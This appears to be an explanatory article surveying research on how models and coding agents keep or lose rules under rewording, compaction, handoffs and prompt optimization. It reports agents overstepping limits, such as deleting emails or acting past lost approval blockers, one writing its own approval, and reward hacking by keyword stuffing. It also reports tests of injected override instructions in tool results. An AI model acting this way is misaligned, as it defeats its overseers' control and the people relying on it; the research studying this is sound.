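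For JSON, the "avoid" wording did best, reversing the order in the other two rows, but only because of GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% with the positive wording to 55.0% with "avoid". The other five models averaged 14.3% with the positive wording and 13.7% with "avoid". Most outputs failed because something surrounded the JSON, typically the marks Markdown uses to display code. The "avoid" wording apparently discouraged GPT-4o mini from adding them. Three of the six models scored between 0% and 1% with every wording, so they provide no evidence about its effect.

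### Whether the best model stays the best

A team that tests models with one wording of an instruction may choose a different model from a team that uses another wording. With the direct instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of the eleven models in WISE. With "Use no word count except N", it fell to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Zhan and colleagues found that 24.1% of model pairs changed order.

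Some pairs of models would change order even if the wording stayed the same, because several models had nearly equal scores. Zhan and colleagues ran the direct instruction twice, in separate experiments, and their published scores show that 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) swapped between the two runs. "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" reversed 7.4% of pairs, which is less than that, so it had no detectable effect on the ranking. The other four forms they ranked reversed 12.7% to 24.1%. Hardly anyone would write the most disruptive form, so rankings based on ordinary instructions are probably more stable than the worst case suggests.

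### Ten related prompts

People who rephrase a request often change something else as well, such as a number in it. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to cover these changes too. They had a language model write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of every kind in the table. Another model, which could see the checkers' code, filtered out variants with errors. The example starts from a request for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words.

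| Kind of variant | Example | Constraint checked | GPT-5 passes the original and all three variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Asks for "a blog-style article" of at least 400 words | The original | 90.4% |
| Distractor | Also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | The original, ignoring the addition | 86.5% |
| Reconfiguration | Asks for "around 450 words" | The new one | 88.7% |

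Only rephrasing keeps the whole request the same. A distractor adds work that the checker doesn't test. Reconfiguration changes the constraint or the task, so a 1,000-word post would pass the original check and fail the new one. The same researchers' experiment with limits from 50 to 800 words was also a reconfiguration, since it changed what the model had to do.

Dong and colleagues' measure, reliable@*k*, is the share of groups of *k* related prompts in which the model passes every prompt. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts but had a reliable@10 of 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%. This was the smallest relative drop among the 46 models tested. The largest was 61.8%, for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

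These drops exaggerate the effect of wording because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even if the ten are identical. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its results were independent, it would pass all ten in about 66% of groups (0.959¹⁰). It did better because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. A score of 78% could therefore come from a model that is unaffected by wording and sometimes fails at random.

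Repeating the same prompt gives a fairer baseline. Dong and colleagues did this with four open models, using random sampling so the outputs could differ.

| Model | Original prompts, one try | Same prompt, all ten tries | Ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

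Varying the prompt lowered these models' scores by 12 to 18 points more than repetition alone did. That difference combines the effects of all three kinds of variant, and the researchers didn't report the same baseline for GPT-5.

The scores for groups of four prompts suggest that rephrasing lowers performance the least. GPT-5's score fell by 5.5 points when it had to pass the original and three rephrasings, compared with 9.4 points for distractors and 7.2 for reconfigurations. If it had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt independently, it would pass all four about 85% of the time. That is lower than all three results, so even part of the 5.5-point drop may be unrelated to wording. Other models may be more sensitive to rephrasing. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) rephrased 200 IFEval prompts three times each and found that a reasoning model did notably worse on the new versions.

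Natural rephrasings like these seem to do much less damage than the stranger sentences in WISE, but the two tests also use different constraints, and most of IFEval's are easier than an exact word count. Dong and colleagues found that the gap between passing single prompts and passing all ten varied widely by constraint. Averaged over six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 3.1 points for including a title and 41.0 points for writing everything in capitals.

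The shop can't find the best wording by asking the model. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rate how confident they were that they would follow each prompt. The ratings scored 0.549 and 0.518 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A linear probe on the models' internal values scored about 0.76, so some information about the likely outcome was present before the models began to write. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models can produce many versions of a prompt but can't tell which will work best. Running each version and checking the outputs is more dependable.

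### One rule in a coding agent's project file

The exact-count tests involve short answers, whereas an agent has to keep following a rule throughout a long job. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the end of the project file that the agent reads at the start. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of each Python function the agent added or changed. They wrote the rule in four styles and ran each version three times on 86 coding tasks.

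The shop could write a rule about logging refunds in the same four ways:

- direct: "Log every refund you issue"
- with a reason: "Log every refund you issue, because the accountant checks the log"
- conditional: "If you issue a refund, log it"
- prohibitive: "Never issue a refund without logging it"

Let *m* stand for "the agent issues this refund" and *t* for "the agent logs it". The conditional version is *m* → *t* and the prohibitive version is ¬(*m* ∧ ¬*t*), which are logically equivalent. Yet the results of the coding experiment differed widely between wordings. A run passed only if every function the agent had added or changed carried the comment.

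| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost the same with the direct sentence but more than 50 points apart with the prohibition. For Opus 5, the difference between the two wordings could be chance. Giving a reason lowered Sonnet 5's score and raised gpt-oss-120b's, so the common advice to explain a rule doesn't hold for every model. The two open models scored very low, but they ran in a different harness from the Claude models, and Tsuchida and colleagues can't tell whether the harness or the models caused the low scores.

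The researchers advise against conditional phrasing because, they say, the agent must first judge whether its own action meets the condition. But the direct sentence contains the same condition, in the words "every Python function you add or modify". The word "every" may explain the difference instead. The direct sentence and the one with a reason both include it, while the conditional and prohibitive sentences refer to "a Python function". An agent that commented only the first function would fail, and "every" may have prompted it to continue. Measuring the share of functions with the comment, instead of the share of perfect runs, would help test this.

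The experiment can't distinguish between such explanations because it used only one sentence per style. In WISE, two sentences that both begin with "Avoid" differed by 18 points, so a single sentence is weak evidence about a whole style. Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also tested only one rule, and the 86 tasks come from ten projects.

### Where the rule sits in the file

Moving a sentence within a file has much less effect than rewriting it, at least in the one large experiment on the subject. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used a similar "@tracked" rule but kept its wording fixed and changed the file around it. The study measured the share of functions that received the comment across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. No function received the comment without the rule.

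Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file, 67.7% with 250 lines and 64.0% with 500 lines, but these differences could be due to chance. In the 250-line file, compliance was 67.7% with the rule near the top and 61.8% with the rule on the last line, which could also be due to chance. Splitting the instructions among several files made no detectable difference. Adding a second file that contradicted the rule, by telling the agent not to put such comments inside functions, also made no detectable difference (63.7% without the contradiction and 64.1% with it).

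These null results vary in strength. The data favoured "no effect" over the alternative by about 10 to 1 for file size and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and the number of files, the experiment could only rule out effects larger than about six points. The 5.9-point difference between top and bottom might therefore be real, but it is far smaller than the 54-point difference between Claude Sonnet 5's best and worst wordings.

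Compliance depended more on the task than on the file. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building an analytics page but to only 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar, though both tasks involved a similar number of functions. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, compliance that started at 70% would fall to about 58% by the tenth function. The decline wasn't steady, however, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan found this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs another test.

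### Making the wording stricter

People often respond to a broken rule by writing it more forcefully. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared plain and stricter wordings of rules on 32 model configurations. The system prompt contained a rule, such as a ban on a word, and the user asked the model to break it. The plain version only stated the rule. A stricter version added clauses, including restrictions on encoded text and an order to ignore attempts to override the rule. The strictest version also gave the model a refusal message to use.

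| Model | Plain | Stricter | Strictest, with a set refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

To pass, a model had to obey the rule and also give the set refusal. DeepSeek V3.1 may have avoided the forbidden word but failed because it refused in its own words, so the drop in the last column doesn't mean that the strictest wording made models break the rule more often.

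The version in the middle column adds clauses that tell the model what to do when a user challenges the rule, which the plain version leaves it to work out, so the gains there don't show that a forceful tone works. For a shop, the equivalent is adding "even if the customer asks you to" to a ban on naming Brewster's, rather than writing the ban in capitals. The user's wording also matters. Models kept to the rule in 85.8% of cases when the user openly asked them to break it, and in 83.1% when an ordinary-looking request would lead to the same violation. For example, a user might ask for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" was forbidden.

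Stronger wording helps some models much more than others. In a second set of tests, the user gave the agent a task, and a document or other tool result contained a conflicting instruction. With no warning about such instructions, Grok 4.20 with reasoning resisted them 31.0% of the time and Nova 2 Lite 31.6%. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised Grok's rate to 88.9% but Nova's only to 35.2%. McCauley and colleagues therefore recommend testing any strengthened prompt on the model that will use it.

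### When the scoring creates the difference

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. If a new wording leads a model to write "The answer is the second option" instead of "B", a program that looks only for "B" will mark a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity earlier studies reported. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six sets of questions, with twelve versions of the prompt for each.

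On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual automatic scoring compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model instead judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, results hardly varied with the prompt under either method.

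This objection doesn't apply to the main results on word counts. A six-word answer can mean the same as a five-word answer, but it still breaks a five-word limit, so no judge could correctly pass it. An opening such as "Here is the answer" could put a good answer over the limit, but Zhan and colleagues found such openings in fewer than 0.4% of outputs under every form they checked. Similarly, the "@tracked" comment is either in the right place or missing.

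The objection does apply to WISE's JSON test. Many outputs contained valid JSON inside Markdown code marks, and IFEval's loose scoring, which can remove the first and last lines, would have accepted some of them. If the shop's software strips those marks anyway, the differences between wordings in that test would largely disappear. The objection applies partly to IFEval++. Dong and colleagues used strict scoring, so a rephrasing that prompted a model to add an introductory line could cause a failure that loose scoring would have avoided.

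A model's decisions can also stay stable when prompts are reworded carefully. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the prompts, and two judges removed every version that had changed a relevant detail. The models' choices showed no statistically reliable shift across the remaining 262 prompts. The models chose between two options, which is closer to deciding on a refund than to counting words, but the prompts contained no rule to follow.

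Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues sampled questions from all six of their question sets and had people judge a model's answers under all twelve prompts. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, but for the other 27%, at least one prompt changed the result. A shop could reword its refund policy, see the same overall accuracy, and still refuse a customer who would have received a refund under the old wording. To find such cases, it has to compare the results of the two versions customer by customer.

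## Rules passed on in summaries and handoffs

When a language model rewords a rule in the middle of a job, usually nobody compares the new version with the original before it takes effect, as someone could if a person had reworded a refund policy. Suppose a manager tells the shop's agent, "Work through the refund requests, but don't pay any until I've approved the list." A few hours later, the agent may be working from a summary that ends "Next step: process the remaining requests." The summary leaves out the manager's condition and gives no sign that there was one.

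Rules can be passed on through compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier context with a shorter summary so that it can continue working. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job fills the window with messages, documents and tool results. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. When the window is about 90% to 95% full, the software running the agent asks a model, normally the one doing the work, to summarize the job so far. The software then discards the history and starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. When that context fills up, the model summarizes the first summary along with everything since. A rule that one summary leaves out can't return unless someone repeats it or the agent finds it in a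 file.

A handoff is a summary, plan or note that one agent uses to pass work to another. For example, one agent might review a refund request, a second plan the steps, and a third issue the payment after reading only the plan.

Compaction mainly threatens rules outside the system prompt. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave three models the same company rules in different places and compared their behaviour before and after compaction. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in a system prompt that the harness kept word for word. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, by 45 when it was in the agent's saved memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool. The shop's refund policy is therefore fairly safe in the system prompt, but the manager's instruction is at risk.

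### Still mentioned but no longer binding

A rule can also lose its force while the handoff still mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a document to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent finds that the required security approval is missing. The handoff calls the approval "a formality" that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

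The missing approval is a blocker, a condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. Sun and colleagues describe each blocker with four fields.

| Field | In the vendor example |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send the document yet |
| Prerequisite | Security approval |
| Responsible party | Whoever can grant the approval |
| Fallback | Request approval |

The handoff in the example included the approval requirement but omitted that work had to stop until approval was given. Searching for the word "approval" would not have revealed the omission, because the word was still there.

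To measure such losses, the researchers ran 1,296 episodes on six model configurations, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini. In every episode, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified the blocker. A model then wrote the handoff, and in a separate call, a model chose an action without seeing the full policy. In 336 episodes, the handoff included the blocker unchanged. In the others, the model writing the handoff had to shorten the record or faced some pressure to continue, such as an existing plan. The table shows the main conditions.

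| Treatment of the blocker in the handoff | Episodes | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on unchanged | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly described as low-risk | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Set against a similar past case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
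| Compressed with its fields kept | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged nearly every blocker, often by deleting it rather than turning it into a caveat. The prerequisite was missing from 73.6% of those handoffs. Leaving the next agent to sort out the approval damaged fewer handoffs but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions.

These results don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the tasks were synthetic, the researchers designed the pressures to weaken the blocker, and a single model response simulated the whole series of handoffs in the repeated compression. The researchers also instructed the acting model to stop for an explicit blocker and to treat a caveat as non-binding. It was following those instructions when it went ahead despite a caveat, so the forbidden actions mostly show how badly the handoff had failed. The results also depended heavily on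 the model. Across all conditions, including the unchanged handoffs, DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking weakened or lost 70.4% of blockers. GPT-5.4 without thinking did so in 2.9% of a smaller set of 68 episodes.

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each one twice with different repairs.

| Change | Acting model recognized the blocker | Forbidden action chosen |
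|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except stop status restored | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| No repair, but a prompt to check for authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The full repair also replaced the recommended action with the safe fallback, which may account for some of the improvement. But in a separate test with new handoffs, adding only the stop status (such as "do not send this yet") cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the prerequisite (such as "security approval is missing") left them at 73.4%. The next agent can read a statement like "security approval is missing" as background information.

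The prompt to check for authorization worked almost as well as the full repair, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. The damage may not matter if a handoff has only one reader. But if the shop's agents reuse the handoff for a later refund or an audit, any reader without the extra prompt may repeat the mistake.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem "constraint drift". A constraint can weaken in an agent's memory, when one agent delegates to another, when information moves between them, when the log omits why an action was allowed, or when breaking the constraint makes the task easier to finish. In one example, an instruction not to delete anything outside a program's login module becomes "clean up irrelevant files". In another, permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit a live system's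 settings. The shop would have the same problem if an agent that may only look up orders sent the note "sort out order 4417" and the next agent took it as permission to pay. This is a position paper, and its examples illustrate the types of drift but don't show how common they are.

### The rules that summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in coding agents on long jobs. In one test, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The first message contains three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness's summary prompt includes an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out an average of 1.93.

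| Model | Rules missing per summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Part of the rise between the first summary and the tenth occurs because the mix of models being averaged changes. When the harness compacted earliest, GPT-5.3-Codex went through about 28 compactions per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five, so more of the later summaries come from the models that lose more rules.

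These losses were hard to detect from the agents' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same on their tasks whether the harness compacted early or late. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents' files, which preserve their work. An agent that has forgotten which features it has built can read its own code, but it can't learn from the code that it was forbidden to use the internet.

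Real conversations show the same pattern. In 44 sessions between programmers and coding agents, the researchers identified 269 constraints that still applied just before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which say what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change or do. The last two rates are based on small samples, with only 39 instructions about how to work. A second model judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but it also found far fewer losses among feature requirements than in the other two groups.

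In the shop example, the instruction "add a column for the refund reason" would probably survive compaction, because the column exists in the spreadsheet. The instruction "Show me the list before you pay anyone" is much more likely to be lost.

### Why survival rates range from 17% to 91%

Other studies report both higher and lower survival rates than the 81% in these real sessions. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) reports that 91% of constraints survived a first compaction, while *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 17%. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Lost in Context Compaction* as COMPINT.

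Zahn and Chana, who mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, placed 20 constraints in a simulated 88-turn conversation. Each constraint departed from a common default, such as a limit of seven retries instead of three. A model summarized the conversation, more work followed, and the model then summarized the summary. The losses were much greater than if each round had preserved 91% of what remained, which would have left 83% after two rounds and 75% after three.

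| Compactions | Total compression | Expected at 91% per round | Measured | Share of the remainder kept in that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 83% | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 75% | 46% | 74% |

Repeated rewriting may not be the only cause of the damage, because the summaries also became more compressed. If the ratios refer to the original 23,000 characters, the first summary had about 2,600 characters and the third about 740. The third would then have 37 characters per constraint if it contained nothing else, and "Retry limit is 7, not 3" takes 23. Summarizing the text three times at a constant length would show how much damage repetition does alone. The averages come from five runs. Zahn and Chana use them to argue for their own memory system, which stores facts in a database.

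When the model lost a constraint, it reverted to the default and continued without any sign of doubt. This is a greater risk for a shop with an unusual 17-day return window than for one with a 30-day window. If a summary omits the number, the agent may well assume 30 days, which would be wrong only for the first shop.

Wang and colleagues made it much harder for a constraint to survive. They put one constraint, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens and never repeated it. The summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories. Averaging the published results by group shows that the 17% figure also combines very different methods.

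| Method | Average share of constraints kept |
|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns, or deleting individual tokens | about 0% |
| Summaries by three open models, including gpt-oss-120b | 9% |
| Summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, from histories of 220,000 tokens | 50% |
| All methods | 17% |

The first row could hardly have come out otherwise, since a rule from the first turn isn't in the last five.

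With a summary template that had a heading for constraints and preferences, GPT-5.4 mini preserved 98% of constraints in research jobs but only 6.7% in ordinary chats. The researchers built each chat history by joining many separate conversations, more than a hundred in the 100,000-token versions. A preference from the first conversation might reasonably have seemed out of date by the end, although the constraint began with the words "For the rest of this session".

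Survival rose to about 90% when the histories from tool-using agents were only 10,000 tokens long, close to the rate in Zahn and Chana's first round. The summaries were nearly as long as those of the 100,000-token histories, so the model had to leave out far less. In the longer histories from these agents, constraints stated later survived more often. gpt-oss-120b preserved 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the most recent message. Adding "This is an important constraint" or repeating the constraint helped somewhat, but neither made survival reliable. A list of constraints kept separately from the summary preserved over 90%.

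The 17% and 91% figures are therefore compatible. A capable model that cuts a short conversation to a tenth of its length will usually keep the constraints, while a weaker model that cuts a very long one to a page usually won't. Before relying on compaction, the shop should check how long its sessions and summaries are and which model writes the summaries.

### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

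An agent may comply with a rule that its summary has dropped, because the rule may never become relevant or may only require what the agent would do anyway. To rule out both explanations, Chen ended each session with a request that would naturally lead the agent to break the rule, such as emailing an outside lawyer when company policy allowed only internal recipients. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, never broke a rule that was still in their context, but after compaction they broke the rule in 30% of episodes.

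In 81 episodes that Chen examined more closely, agents broke none of the 18 rules that had survived in the summary and 40% of the 63 that had disappeared. Across all seven models, agents that had never received a rule broke it 47% of the time, so losing a rule had nearly the same effect as never stating it. When rules were lost, violations rose most for those specific to one company, from 0% to 50%. They rose by only six percentage points for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

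The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, violation rates were 7% to 13% for all three acting models Chen tried. With summaries by DeepSeek V4 Flash, they were 33% to 93%. GLM-5.1 seemed very safe when it used its own summaries, but it broke the rule in 53% of runs with DeepSeek's. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, but the gap is large. If a cheaper model writes the summaries, that model should be tested as well.

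In February 2026, Meta's director of AI alignment reported that an agent had deleted her emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, which had to go through a full inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before the conversation was compacted into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, although the user had only told it to continue. The sessions started from 20 summaries, five of which had kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%).

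Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In some of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval or asked for confirmation while already deleting.

Salle and colleagues found a much weaker connection between dropping a rule from a summary and breaking it in their coding tasks. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be chance. In the real programming sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), which could also be chance. Compaction can't explain most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations on ProgramBench, because in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

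The results probably differ because the studies by Chen and by Wang and colleagues created situations in which the missing rule mattered, while it seldom mattered in the coding tasks. Another of Wang and colleagues' tests supports this. They took 126 constraints from real software requests and removed nearly all of them with a method that deletes individual tokens. gpt-oss-120b then chose between a compliant and a non-compliant response. It picked the compliant one 80.2% of the time, and 97.6% of the time when the researchers added the constraint back. Many of the constraints described ordinary good practice or had left traces elsewhere in the history.

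An instruction to wait for the manager's approval is different, because the task leads the agent to make payments. A realistic test would force a compaction halfway through a batch of refunds, tell the agent to continue, and check whether it pays anyone without approval.

### Prompts that optimizers rewrite

Models also rewrite the prompts that developers give to other models. A prompt optimizer is a program that has a model propose new versions of a prompt, tests each on examples, and keeps the one with the best score. The score often measures only whether answers are correct, even if the prompt also contains rules about format or sources.

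*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether a prompt's other rules survive when an optimizer rewrites it and scores only the correctness of the answers. The original prompt required a JSON object "and nothing else", citations, a fixed reply to unanswerable questions, and answers of at most 20 words. Three optimizers (GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to rewrite it for Claude Haiku 4.5.

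The new prompts kept the key phrase of each rule in 61 of 63 cases. On questions that required combining several paragraphs, measured violations of the rules on citations, unanswerable questions and length rose sharply, mostly because a 200-token limit cut responses off. The new prompts led the model to reason before answering, so 14% to 47% of responses ended before the JSON object appeared, and the checker counted each of these as breaking all the rules that applied to its content. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model followed those three rules about as well as before, and the share of correct answers rose from 19% to between 55% and 64%.

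The format rule did become less effective. With the longer limit, 26% to 62% of responses contained reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 3% under the original prompt. The original prompt hadn't worked well either, since most of its responses had code marks around the object, but software can easily remove those. The words "and nothing else" may have remained alongside new wording that encouraged the model to reason aloud. Han and Kim searched only for key phrases, so they couldn't detect such a contradiction.

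The instructions that optimizers give to the rewriting model can also create risks. *PrefPO* (2026) tells it to keep "the core task exactly the same" but doesn't mention side conditions. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) asks for a more concise prompt because the current one may contain "overly specific" wording. A model following that instruction could delete the shop's exception for clearance items, and the deletion won't lower the score if none of the scoring examples involves an opened, faulty clearance item. The shop should add at least one scoring example for every exception before it lets an optimizer rewrite the policy.

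## Ways to make a rule hold: training, checking and enforcement in code

An agent will sometimes break even a well-worded rule that reaches it intact. The easiest remedy is to check each output and ask for another if it breaks the rule. If that isn't enough, a developer can train the model against the checker or move the decision from the model into code.

### Checking the output and trying again

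Rejection sampling means generating several answers to the same request and keeping one that passes a check. Of the methods Dong and colleagues tried, it most improved models' reliability across groups of ten related prompts. With one answer per prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten prompts in 71.0% of groups. The much smaller Qwen3-4B beat that result with three answers per prompt. The gains levelled off at about 12 answers.

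Their other recipes helped less. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on prompts similar to the test's raised its score from 34.8% to over 45%, while fine-tuning on general instructions lowered it slightly. The researchers derived both the training and test prompts from IFEval and removed only exact duplicates, so some of the gain came from practice for the test. More reasoning usually helped, especially with GPT-5 mini, though it lowered Qwen3-32B's score. Predictions of which prompts a model would follow were too inaccurate to rely on.

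Retries seem to help less when a prompt contains many constraints. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models.

| Remedy | Models | Effect on the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan first | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | No consistent gain |
| Check and revise the answer | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up by 0, 3.7 and 11.5 points |
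| Make five attempts | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick | Up by 22, 22 and 24 points at most |

Revision and retries let models handle one or two more constraints before they failed most prompts. With a plan, GPT-5.5 failed most prompts at seven constraints instead of eight. A larger output limit helped DeepSeek V4 Pro more than planning did, raising its failure point from three constraints to five, so developers should rule out truncated answers before trying more complex fixes.

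If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For *p* = 0.2 and five attempts, the formula gives 67%. Vasileva found only about two fifths of the gain it predicts. The five answers were nearly always different texts, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. In the extreme case, a model that always succeeds on one prompt in five and never on the rest also averages 20%, but retries would not help it. Claude Opus 4.6 failed this consistently on seven spacecraft cases, which it got wrong 70 times out of 70. Running a failed case five more times is an easy way to find out whether retries help.

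Both studies counted a prompt as solved if any answer passed the benchmark's own checker, so their results show what retries achieve with a perfect checker. With a less accurate judge, retries can't reduce the failure rate below a certain level. Suppose 30 of every 100 drafts break a rule, and a judge catches 60% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It passes 12 bad drafts and about 66 good ones, so around 15% of the drafts it passes still break the rule. Further attempts make it more likely that some draft passes, but they don't change that 15%.

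Retrying also works only if the output hasn't taken effect yet. The shop can discard a 54-word product description before anyone sees it, but a retry can't undo a refund it has already paid. The shop therefore has to check actions such as refunds after the agent decides on them but before they are carried out.

### Training against a checker

A checker can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring responses more likely. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody has to grade the responses, so developers can train on as many prompts as they can generate.

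Pyatkin and colleagues trained models this way on roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The constraints came from IFEval and from 29 new types written for training, which the researchers kept separate from the 58 in IFBench. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and responses that satisfied more constraints scored higher. A typical run took about a day on eight GPUs. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

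| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, with unseen constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, general quality of answers | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The gain on IFBench is good evidence that some of the skill carries over to new constraints, since the model had never trained on the ones in that test. Accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting constraints.

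More varied training data helped. Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better than those trained on fewer, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. Models trained on a wider range of numbers than appeared in the test did as well as those trained on the test's own range, and often better.

The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They used the same prompts, constraints and starting model for both. Reinforcement learning scored 89.7% against 79.7% on IFEval, but only 30.6% against 29.3% on IFBench. At least in that comparison, most of its advantage was on constraints the model had practised.

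### Passing the check without doing the job

The fall in AlpacaEval from 33.5 to 21.3 means the trained model gave worse answers in general. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and the answer had to include certain keywords and be at least 972 words long. A trained model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure.

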